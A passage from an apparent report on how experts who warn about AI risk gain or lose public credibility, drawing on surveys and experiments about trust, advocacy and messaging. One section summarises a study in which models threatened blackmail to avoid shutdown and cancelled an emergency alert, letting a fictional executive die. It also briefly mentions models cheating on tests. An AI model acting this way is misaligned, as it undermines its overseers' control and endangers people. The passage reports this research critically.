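Governments have also set up standing panels with written rules about who can sit on them. The EU's panel advises the officials who enforce its AI Act and can alert them to dangers from general-purpose models. The UN's panel produces an annual summary of the evidence for member states. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, reviews research on general-purpose AI. Around 100 experts contribute to it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair.

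| | Qualifications | Independence | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (up to 60 members) | Current scientific or technical expertise in AI. The call for applications asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience | Members must be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of interests | Gender and geography |
| UN scientific panel (40 members) | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest. UN staff can't join | Gender and geography, with at most two members from any country or institution |
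| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair recruits the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel | The writers, not the governments, decide what the report says | Advisers from about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The EU comes closest to requiring a credential, but "or equivalent experience" would allow someone like Soares to qualify, at least on paper. The UN's phrase "related field" is much looser and allows lawyers, economists and social scientists. That breadth suits a panel that has to cover AI's effects on society, but officials who want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon need people who have tested models.

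The rules on independence differ more. The EU excludes anyone who isn't independent of the companies, which rules out the people who know most about unreleased systems. The UN would accept a company employee who disclosed the connection. The EU's strictness makes sense for a body that can trigger an investigation of a particular company's model, since even an honest employee would have a serious conflict of interest. A body that only summarises research has more to gain from inside knowledge. Neither rule addresses safety researchers' dependence on donors who are worried about AI, although a declaration of interests may reveal it.

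None of the three has a rule about balancing opinions on how dangerous AI is. A panel could meet every requirement on gender and nationality even if all its members agreed with Hinton, or all agreed with LeCun. The omission is understandable, because nationality is easy to check, while a quota for opinions would require officials to decide which opinions deserve seats and would encourage applicants to exaggerate their views. Without such a rule, though, a great deal depends on whoever makes the appointments. Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe himself, recruits the writers of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report describes disagreements among experts at some length, which is the best available safeguard, but readers have to trust that he and his colleagues have described the other side fairly.

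Careful rules can't make everybody accept the result, either. When the UN General Assembly voted on the members of its panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The American delegation argued that the UN should not be setting up such a panel at all, so better-qualified members would not have changed its vote.

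## What makes the public believe a speaker?

A speaker's qualifications don't always persuade ordinary listeners either, because they judge her intentions as well as her competence.

In *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, the psychologists Fiske and Dupree (2014) argue that people quickly decide whether a stranger is on their side, and only then whether she is competent. Someone who seems to be on their side strikes them as warm, and therefore as trustworthy. In an online survey of how Americans see various professions, respondents rated scientists, engineers and professors as competent but cold. *They never appear on TV*, a study of how people in South Africa and Germany view prominent scientists, reports that the survey's respondents felt both admiration and resentment towards these professions. Fiske says in the Association for Psychological Science's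 *A Matter of Trust* that people believe scientists have the knowledge but don't necessarily trust their intentions. Many suspect them of wanting more research money, wanting to hurt corporations or showing off.

A common scale for measuring trust in experts divides it into expertise (competent, experienced), integrity (honest, fair) and benevolence (responsible, considerate). Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) developed the scale in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. They had 237 people read an invented blog post in which a scientist described his research on a drug meant to sharpen thinking, then rate him on pairs of opposite adjectives. The ratings fell into these three groups, as did those from a second sample of 345 people. In an experiment with another 137 people, all three ratings varied with how the source was presented.

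Readers who found the blogger honest also tended to think he meant well (the correlation between integrity and benevolence was 0.63). Their ratings of his competence were much less closely related to whether they thought he meant well (0.37). A doctorate or a good forecasting record is mainly evidence of expertise, so it may do little for a speaker whose audience doubts her motives. The readers were mostly young, educated women in Germany, and other audiences may connect the three qualities differently.

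### How Americans see AI scientists

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly asks a national panel of American adults what they think of scientists. *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports that in November 2023 half of the panel rated scientists in general and the other half rated climate scientists. In February 2024 the first half rated "scientists working on artificial intelligence" and the second half rated scientists in general. Each half had 750 to 800 people. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2024).

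| Statement | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| They are trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| They share my values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| They create unintended consequences | 37% | 40% | 59% |

AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 20 percentage points on competence and 31 on trustworthiness. Much of the gap in trustworthiness came from people without an opinion. 45% neither agreed nor disagreed that AI scientists are trustworthy, compared with 27% for scientists in general. Distrust was also about twice as common for AI scientists, at 27% compared with 13%.

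These attitudes didn't soften as people got used to chatbots. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir et al., 2025) analysed the panel's answers from 2023 to 2025 and found that people rated AI scientists worse overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* adds that the ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025. Respondents' ideology and choice of media predicted their views of climate scientists much better than their views of AI scientists.

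"Scientists working on artificial intelligence" could mean engineers training larger models or researchers who want them to stop. The survey didn't separate the two, so its low ratings don't show that the public distrusts people who warn about AI. A respondent who thinks AI scientists are causing unintended consequences already agrees with part of what safety researchers say. The low ratings might therefore help a speaker whom listeners see as a critic of the field and hurt one whom they see as a member of it, and many safety researchers are both.

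### Practising what one preaches

Experiments, unlike polls, can show what causes listeners to believe one speaker more than another. Some of the clearest experiments on motives are about climate change. In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading researcher who urges the audience to save energy and recommends a public policy. An audience member then asks how much energy he uses at home. Half the participants read that he had a modest home with efficient appliances, and the other half that he had a large home with a high energy bill.

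In a 2019 experiment, a researcher averaged +0.51 on a credibility scale from −1 to +1 when he described his electricity use as frugal, and +0.07 when he described it as wasteful. An earlier version, which the same team published in 2016, found averages of +0.55 and 0.00. In both conditions of the 2019 study, the researcher had more than 150 publications, including some in *Science* and *Nature*, so a distinguished record did not prevent the loss of credibility.

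The scale exaggerates the damage somewhat, because one of its six items is about whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, which is exactly what the experimenters changed. That item can't account for the whole drop of 0.44, since the average would have fallen by only 0.33 even if every participant had moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on it. But another item is about whether he has good reasons for his behaviour, so the overlap between the scale and what the experimenters changed may account for more of the drop.

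Support for his policies fell much less. For five of the six policies, including a carbon tax, it was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he was wasteful. For the most popular policy, renewable energy, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The drop in credibility was 22% of the scale's full range, while the drop in policy support was only about 5% of its range. Participants thought far less of the man and only slightly less of his advice. (They were also more liberal than Americans in general, and nobody checked how long the effects lasted.)

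A speaker can regain credibility by changing the behaviour that damaged it. In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a researcher who used to fly constantly or waste energy at home but had since changed his habits. Participants found him about as credible as one with a small carbon footprint, even if he had changed only partly. *No harm in being self-corrective*, an experiment that used the scale developed by Hendriks and colleagues, similarly found that researchers gained trust by criticising their own work and saying how they would improve it.

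These results suggest a serious problem for people who warn about AI while building it. The head of an AI company who says that the technology might kill everyone, and then trains a bigger model, is much more inconsistent than a climate scientist whose house wastes energy. If listeners react in the same way, his warnings will reduce his credibility, and an employee who resigns will regain some. That could partly explain why Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted so much more attention than similar warnings from people who stayed. It might also explain why his remaining OpenAI shares caused such trouble, and why promising to give away the proceeds was a sensible response.

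The comparison is only suggestive, because the wasteful climate scientist had no excuse, whereas AI executives say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build the same thing. Audiences do seem to make allowances of this kind. *No One's Perfect*, a Behavioral Scientist essay about the climate research, reports that participants minded a researcher's flights less than his energy use at home, although flying is a much bigger part of a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people regard flying as part of the job. Listeners might make the same allowance for a safety researcher at Anthropic, or they might object to the job itself.

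### Changing the messenger

Speakers' titles seem to matter less than their conduct, at least in the one large experiment that has varied the messenger on an AI topic. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a discussion paper from the IZA institute, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested 2,142 Americans who matched the national population on basic characteristics. Some read that AI saves energy and others that it consumes huge amounts, with each message attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither message. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

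| Message | Change compared with the control group, from a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from the good news to the bad news shifted people's responses by about 50 points, while switching the messenger shifted them by two at most. Of the roughly 14 outcomes Brodeur and colleagues report, the messenger made a significant difference to only one, how much people wanted a fridge with AI. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one significant result by luck alone, so this result is weak evidence that the messenger matters.

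Scientific authority may still matter, because both groups had reason to think that science supported the claim. In the news version, a journalist was reporting what scientists had found. The experiment shows that people don't need to hear a finding from the scientist in person. To learn whether credentials matter, Brodeur and colleagues would have needed a third messenger with no scientific backing, such as a blogger giving his own opinion. Electricity use is also a fairly ordinary subject, and people may want better credentials from somebody who predicts the end of the world.

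Speakers can also offer evidence instead of their own or other people's authority. Kim's (2025) University of Missouri dissertation, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, compared the two approaches, though again on climate change. She gave 1,435 Americans either an article predicting that parts of Miami Beach would flood almost daily by the end of the century or an unrelated article about Nobel laureates. One version of the Miami article relied on testimony, quoting scientists, naming institutions such as NASA and stressing that experts agreed. The other relied on demonstration, explaining why warm water expands, how satellites and tide gauges measure sea level, and how a climate model turns those measurements into a forecast.

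Readers of the demonstration accepted the prediction slightly more than readers of the version listing distinguished scientists, by 0.20 points on a seven-point scale. Reading either version instead of the Nobel article made about four times as much difference (0.81 points), so making the case at all mattered more than how it was made. The demonstration's advantage was 0.31 points among people who had little trust in scientists beforehand and essentially zero among people who had high trust. This makes sense, because a list of distinguished scientists won't impress people who distrust scientists.

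The likely reason is that readers found the demonstration less pushy than the testimony. They were less inclined to say that the article had tried to manipulate them or make a decision for them, but they did not find the demonstration significantly more credible. Neither version changed support for climate policies. As in the experiment on the wasteful researcher, people's beliefs were only loosely connected to what they wanted the government to do.

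If the result carries over to AI, open letters signed by famous people will work least well on the people who most need persuading. A speaker could instead show them a model cheating on a test and explain how researchers caught it. Kim's demonstration could take readers from scientists' long record of sea measurements to the forecast, but for AI extinction risk, some of the steps between today's measurements and the prediction are disputed, so a demonstration can cover only the first part of the argument.

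The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, ran one of the earliest studies of messages about extinction from AI. It showed American and Dutch participants existing news articles and videos about the danger from AI, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. Participants said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels and would prefer scholarly articles if they wanted to learn more.

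People's stated preferences may be a poor guide to what persuades them, since the same participants reacted more to videos than to text. A television clip featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well, and one reader of the study suggested that his reputation for genius was the reason. Another doubted this and credited James Barrat, a much less famous man who spoke very smoothly in the clip. The data can't settle this, because each survey had only 50 viewers and the clips differed in many ways. The study also had no control group, and its participants were probably better educated and more liberal than the public.

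### Famous names and an actual incident

By the summer of 2026, campaigners had real incidents to describe as well as famous people to quote. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports tests by Engagious, a consultancy that was looking for messages to build support for AI safety rules. Engagious played scripts to separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions.

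The script for the first round, on 28 and 29 July, cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies making the technology, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this "fairly convincing" and conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of July's attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that the first groups had treated as conjecture now seemed real, and the new script convinced conservatives as well as liberals.

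This result is plausible, and it fits what Kim found about showing people evidence. But it comes from a small qualitative study by a consultancy, which did not report how many people took part. Several things also changed between rounds, any of which could have contributed to the result. The second script included a more open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one that it is dehumanising. More of the facts about the attack had also come out by the second round, and participants may have absorbed some of the general mood even if they couldn't name the company.

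The first round also can't show whom the conservatives distrusted, because they heard three names together. They might have believed Musk alone but not Altman, or disliked taking advice from any chief executive. Engagious didn't test a professor or a former employee. Its result is therefore evidence against using those three executives together to persuade conservatives, not against expert warnings in general.

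The second script still required trust, because participants who hadn't heard of the attack had to take Engagious's word that it had happened. A report of an event is easier to believe than a prediction because the listener knows she could look it up. A campaigner who exaggerated the story would rely on the same trust, and would probably lose it once somebody checked.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker can apparently win support for safety rules without convincing anybody that AI might destroy humanity. Conservatives preferred the specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation". Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health and prosperity.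 It isn't clear how well a professional campaign promoting AI's benefits would have done.

### An evening at Harvard

The clearest data on how an audience responds to a well-known campaigner come from Nate Soares's appearance at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

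About 180 people attended, and the two men could match both surveys for 89 of them. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. Participants had chosen from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median moved up by only one range. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

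Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most after about an hour of discussion. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and eight didn't change them. If experts were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, the two who changed would both go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, which is possible, but two people are far too few to show it.

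A survey like this can show that the people in the room answered differently after the event. The event was probably the cause, since little else is likely to have changed their minds between the two surveys. But a control group would have shown how much of the change came from the arguments. If half of the audience had heard Soares and the other half a lecture on black holes, any effect of answering the same question twice would have appeared in both groups. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard somebody argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously.

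The audience had also chosen to come. People who think the idea is ridiculous might have reacted with irritation, but they mostly stayed at home. Some who came may have been unimpressed and left without filling in the second survey. If everyone outside the 89 had kept their opinion, the average change across the whole audience would have been about three points instead of six.

The results therefore provide little evidence of how persuasive Soares would be elsewhere, and almost none of why he was persuasive at Harvard. He has no doctorate, but Harvard organised the event, and a Harvard physicist took him seriously. Listeners may have responded to his argument, his manner or the university's name, and nobody repeated the talk with a different speaker or at a less prestigious venue.

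### Credentials, motives or events?

The evidence is strongest that perceived motives affect whether people find a speaker credible. Attari and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people, got nearly the same result twice, and showed that a change in the speaker's behaviour could reverse it. However, they studied climate change, and the effect on what people wanted governments to do was small. The evidence for credentials is much weaker, partly because none of these experiments compared a qualified speaker on AI risk with an unqualified one. Concrete events may well be more persuasive than either, since they swayed people who were unmoved by famous names, but the evidence for this so far comes mostly from Engagious's focus groups.

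A better test would be easy to run. Researchers could give a few thousand people the same warning, randomly attribute it to a professor, a chief executive, a former employee or a YouTuber, and mention the Hugging Face attack in half of the versions. Kim paid her participants about $2,150 in total ($1.50 each), less than half of what one pro-AI campaign offered for a single TikTok video.

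## What does advocacy cost in credibility and accuracy?

Advocacy is public communication meant to bring about a particular policy or action, and speakers who use their own money or reputation to warn about AI usually have such an aim. Evidence-based communication reports what is known, how well it is known and what is disputed, without trying to produce a particular response. Many people who talk about AI risk try to do both in the same interview, which may reduce trust in them or lead them to make claims that go further than the evidence.

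### Effective or honest?

The Stanford climate scientist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known description of this conflict in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that as a scientist he was bound to include every doubt and caveat, but as a human being he wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. That required public support and therefore media coverage, which he said meant offering scary scenarios and saying little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find a balance "between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

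Schneider's critics usually left out the last sentence. In 1996 Julian Simon, a prominent opponent of environmental pessimism, even attributed to him the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Schneider replied in the same newspaper, *APS News*, that he had been complaining about soundbites and had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means. By then, his candid remark about the temptation to exaggerate had been helping his opponents for years. Their criticism had some basis, though, because hoping to be both effective and honest is no guide for a speaker who can't be both.

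In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles an expert can take. A pure scientist publishes findings and stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions when asked. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and an honest broker sets out the range of choices and what is known about each. If a visitor asks where to eat, an issue advocate recommends one restaurant and an honest broker hands over a guide to all of them.

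Pielke thought all four roles were legitimate. He objected to experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science, which he called stealth issue advocacy. That charge doesn't apply to PauseAI, whose name makes its policy clear. Yoshua Bengio is in a more delicate position because he chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews evidence without recommending particular policies, and has also signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence. He can do both honestly if audiences know which job he is doing, but a reader who dislikes the ban may trust the report less.

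### Does advocacy make a scientist less credible?

Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* reports that Schneider asked a seminar whether "scientific advocate" was an oxymoron. He said the answer would have been a resounding yes twenty years earlier, and that tolerance for advocacy had grown since then, but only up to a point. Until recently, scientists who worried about the limits of that tolerance had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

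John Kotcher and colleagues ran an experiment in 2014 to test whether advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility, and published the results in 2017. They showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview about climate change. The biography described him as either a climate scientist or the chief meteorologist at a local television station, according to IFLScience. In the most neutral post he reported that carbon dioxide had reached 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action without specifying what kind, or recommended limiting emissions from coal-fired power plants.

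One of Kotcher's colleagues wrote in The Conversation that none of these posts noticeably reduced Wilson's credibility or that of scientists in general. Wilson lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants, and Eos describes that loss as slight. Kotcher said in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to engage in certain forms of advocacy.

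The researchers suspect that participants objected to nuclear power rather than to advocacy. That is plausible, but the experiment included only one policy of that kind, so other explanations are possible. Participants may have been surprised to hear a climate scientist recommend nuclear power, or may have thought that reactors were outside his field. The experiment could also have missed small effects, because with about 206 people per post, a standard comparison of two posts would detect a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings) only half the time.

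The advocacy was also mild. Participants read one post and never saw the interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. Wilson was an older white man who matched the stereotype of a scientist, so participants may have given him more freedom than they would give others. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned that it was not "a green light" for scientists to say anything they like.

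A newer Dutch experiment found that advocacy can even increase credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version only explained the effects on the climate, and the other told readers to get rid of their tiles. Readers found the professor more credible when he advocated, mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action.

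The advocating professor also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden and admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate. Either remark could have raised his credibility without any advocacy. Americans trust a climate researcher more when he saves energy at home, so the professor's personal example may account for much of the result. The experiment therefore supports combining advocacy with personal example and modesty, but it can't show the effect of advocacy alone.

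Surveys show fairly broad tolerance for scientists who advocate. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that 83% wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter of respondents typically chose the middle of the scale on such questions, so roughly half were probably in favour. The question didn't name a policy, so those in favour may have been imagining policies they already supported. Wilson's experience with nuclear power suggests that some would change their minds on hearing the details.

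Endorsing a politician seems to be much riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) randomly assigned people to learn about the endorsement or not. Trump supporters who learned about it trusted *Nature* much less and trusted scientists in general less. They also requested far fewer of the journal's articles about how well vaccines worked. Biden supporters trusted the journal and scientists slightly more, if at all. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

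*Nature* therefore lost trust among the readers it most needed to reach about vaccines, and did almost nothing to help Biden. Its editors could reply that they had a duty to speak whatever the effect, but the experiment is evidence against defending an endorsement on the grounds that it will persuade voters.

### Admitting uncertainty

Schneider's bind holds only if admitting doubts makes a speaker less persuasive. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how admitting uncertainty affects trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read reports on topics such as unemployment, migration and global warming that gave a figure either alone or with its uncertainty.

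Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little. Verbal statements, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, caused most of the drop, while numerical ranges caused little or none. A speaker who worries about seeming evasive is therefore better off saying "between 4% and 6%" than "around 5%, though nobody is sure".

That advice works well for measurable quantities, such as how often a model cheats on a test, but it is less clear that it works for p(doom). The figures in the experiments came from official statistics or scientific measurement, and their ranges reflected known limits of the data. When a safety researcher puts the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 50%, the range reflects how little anyone can calculate, and an audience could reasonably trust her less. Participants in the experiments also didn't hear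 a second expert give a range of 0% to 0.01%.

### How far does this apply to AI?

Most of this research is about climate change, and most of the rest is about health and official statistics. Speakers on AI differ from speakers in those fields in several ways that could make advocacy more or less damaging to them.

Americans trust AI scientists much less than climate scientists. Climate scientists who recommend limits on coal can also point to broad agreement that emissions cause warming. If an AI researcher recommends halting AI development, she can expect someone equally qualified to say publicly that the danger is imaginary, so her recommendation may look more like a personal opinion.

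People who speak publicly about AI have an advantage over those who speak about the climate because AI was a much less partisan subject, at least until recently. Walter and colleagues combined Americans' views of scientists into a five-point scale, on which liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023. The gap for AI scientists was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. A warning about AI can therefore still reach people who would ignore climate warnings because of who usually gives them.

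If Zhang's result applies here, a campaign could quickly lose that advantage by becoming identified with one party. The campaigners' allies now include Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, which probably helps them avoid this. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing camps had already polarised the field. She thinks policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

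Dr Wilson's nuclear post suggests another rule of thumb, that a speaker's credibility depends more on which policy she advocates than on whether she advocates. By that rule, calling for safety testing would do little harm to her credibility, because the American focus groups that heard Engagious's scripts liked the idea. Calling for a permanent worldwide ban might harm it more. Nobody seems to have repeated Kotcher's experiment with an AI researcher, though it would need only a new biography and six new posts.

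### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz makes videos about AI safety for Species, a YouTube channel with more than 300,000 subscribers. He said at a Frame Fellowship event that one of his videos had initially flopped. It described an Anthropic test in which a chatbot hinted that it might blackmail someone to avoid being switched off. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz said the video went on to get 10 million views.

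In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

The detail about murder comes from a more extreme version, in which Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and an automatic alert is about to summon help. The model can cancel the alert, a power intended for false alarms, but Kyle will die if it does. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the setup extremely contrived and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use.

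So Spartz didn't invent the detail. Deliberately cancelling a rescue to get rid of somebody would be murder if the person were real, so the word describes the scenario fairly well. But a title like that leaves out that Kyle didn't exist and that the researchers had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways of reaching its goal. The word "blackmail" had the same fault, since the affair was fictional too. Adding "in a simulation" would have corrected either title, though it might have reduced views.

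Even the corrected title would be alarmist if the models were only acting out a story, as a critic might say. The paper has some evidence that they weren't. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. That suggests its behaviour didn't depend on treating the scenario as fiction. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and a title is too short to cover that argument.

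The figure comes from Spartz himself, and a video can become popular for reasons other than its title. But a creator who tests several titles and keeps the most clicked will tend to end up with the most alarming one, even if he never meant to exaggerate. Viewers can't tell that he tried a milder one. Fact-checking every title before testing it would limit the damage, since the chosen title would at least be true.

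Spartz keeps the views that a misleading title brings, but the harm may come later and fall on other people. Breakthrough Institute's *America's Honest Brokers* argues that issue advocates and honest brokers have the same duty to be accurate, because each claim that turns out to be false risks further alienating people who already distrust scientists. A viewer who discovers that no one was in danger may discount the next warning, even a careful one from someone else.

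Spartz has since moved towards stories about how superhuman AI might take over the world, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Fiction that viewers recognise as fiction is in one way more honest than a factual video with a misleading title, but a vivid story can make its events seem more likely than they are.

### The theme that people ranked last

Extinction does badly when people choose which messages would move them to act, though "murder" may attract viewers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

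Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, followed by those about inequality and mental health, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this last result by saying that existential risk was weakest "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst for most groups, but it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

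This kind of test measures only relative appeal. In each question, participants choose one message as most compelling and one as least compelling. If those choices score +1 and −1, the scores always add up to zero, so some theme has to come out negative even if participants found all 18 messages gripping. A single bad message can also pull down a theme's average. One line about an AI therapist accounted for much of the mental health theme's low score, and without it the theme averaged about zero. No one checked whether participants later signed a petition.

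Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that extinction is a poor theme because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These findings come from psychological research on other subjects, and the team admits it has no direct evidence that they apply to AI. The researchers also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, had such an effect. They say many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

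Their other evidence is now dated. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low up to September 2025, even around famous open letters, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of teenagers' deaths. A year later, Coxon's warning about extinction drew an enormous audience, and legislators in two countries proposed bans on superintelligence. Views don't show that people will act, and the Hugging Face attack had already given people something concrete to fear. But it is no longer safe to say that the subject can't get the public's attention.

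### Should she lead with jobs?

Suppose a speaker thinks extinction is the gravest danger from AI and believes the test results. She can talk about extinction and persuade fewer people, or talk about jobs and children and leave out her main reason for speaking.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with nearer harms, both because those messages scored well and because they think the resulting rules can also reduce catastrophic risks. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators who can do all that for chatbots will be better prepared for more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually came together. But they concede that campaigns could stall at age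 limits for chatbots, and that politicians might then feel they had dealt with AI.

MIRI argues for stating alarming views plainly. In its 2024 communications strategy, it openly stated that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urged people who work in AI policy to state their real beliefs loudly and often. He thinks listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment and will treat extinction as a fringe idea if she mentions it as though it were shameful. If she presents it as a sensible concern, they are likely to consider it seriously.

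Experts also have practical reasons to be candid. A legislator who hears only about jobs will propose retraining schemes, which do nothing to prevent people from losing control of an AI system. If every worried expert talks only about milder concerns, each will hear only those concerns from the others and conclude that she is unusually worried.

ControlAI's experience gives some support to this. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its adviser Leticia García Martínez described briefing British parliamentarians directly about the danger and finding that very few knew much about it. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's campaign statement.

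That success is weaker evidence for candour than it looks. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, then asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician could sign it because she trusts the laureates or likes regulation. Nobody briefed a comparable group of politicians about jobs instead to see how many would sign a statement.

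ControlAI also hasn't always been as candid about the remedy as about the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" as an example of the titles on videos the group has made with creators. If extinction is as likely as the group fears, that title exaggerates how much a single viewer can do about it in 17 seconds.

Critics can also blame candid speakers for what their listeners do. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The attack has no bearing on whether the book is right, and campaigners who ask for laws are not asking for violence. But a speaker who tells millions of people that everyone may die should expect a few of them to be unstable,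 and has good reason to condemn violence each time she gives the warning.

Candour, like giving up shares, is evidence that a speaker is sincere, but not that she is right. It does let listeners look for problems with her claim, which they can't do if she hides it by talking about jobs instead.

Most speakers can probably avoid the choice. Someone who is worried about both jobs and extinction can honestly begin with jobs, as long as she doesn't let the audience think that jobs are her main reason for speaking. A fair test is whether she would mind the audience learning her main reason. van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which trust fell when scientists tried to persuade people who had expected only information, but not when the scientists were open about their motives. A speaker can be open about hers in one sentence, such as "I got into this because I'm afraid of something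 worse, and I'll come to that." If she leaves it out and a journalist later finds her p(doom), she will seem to have been hiding an agenda.

### How much evidence does a policy need?

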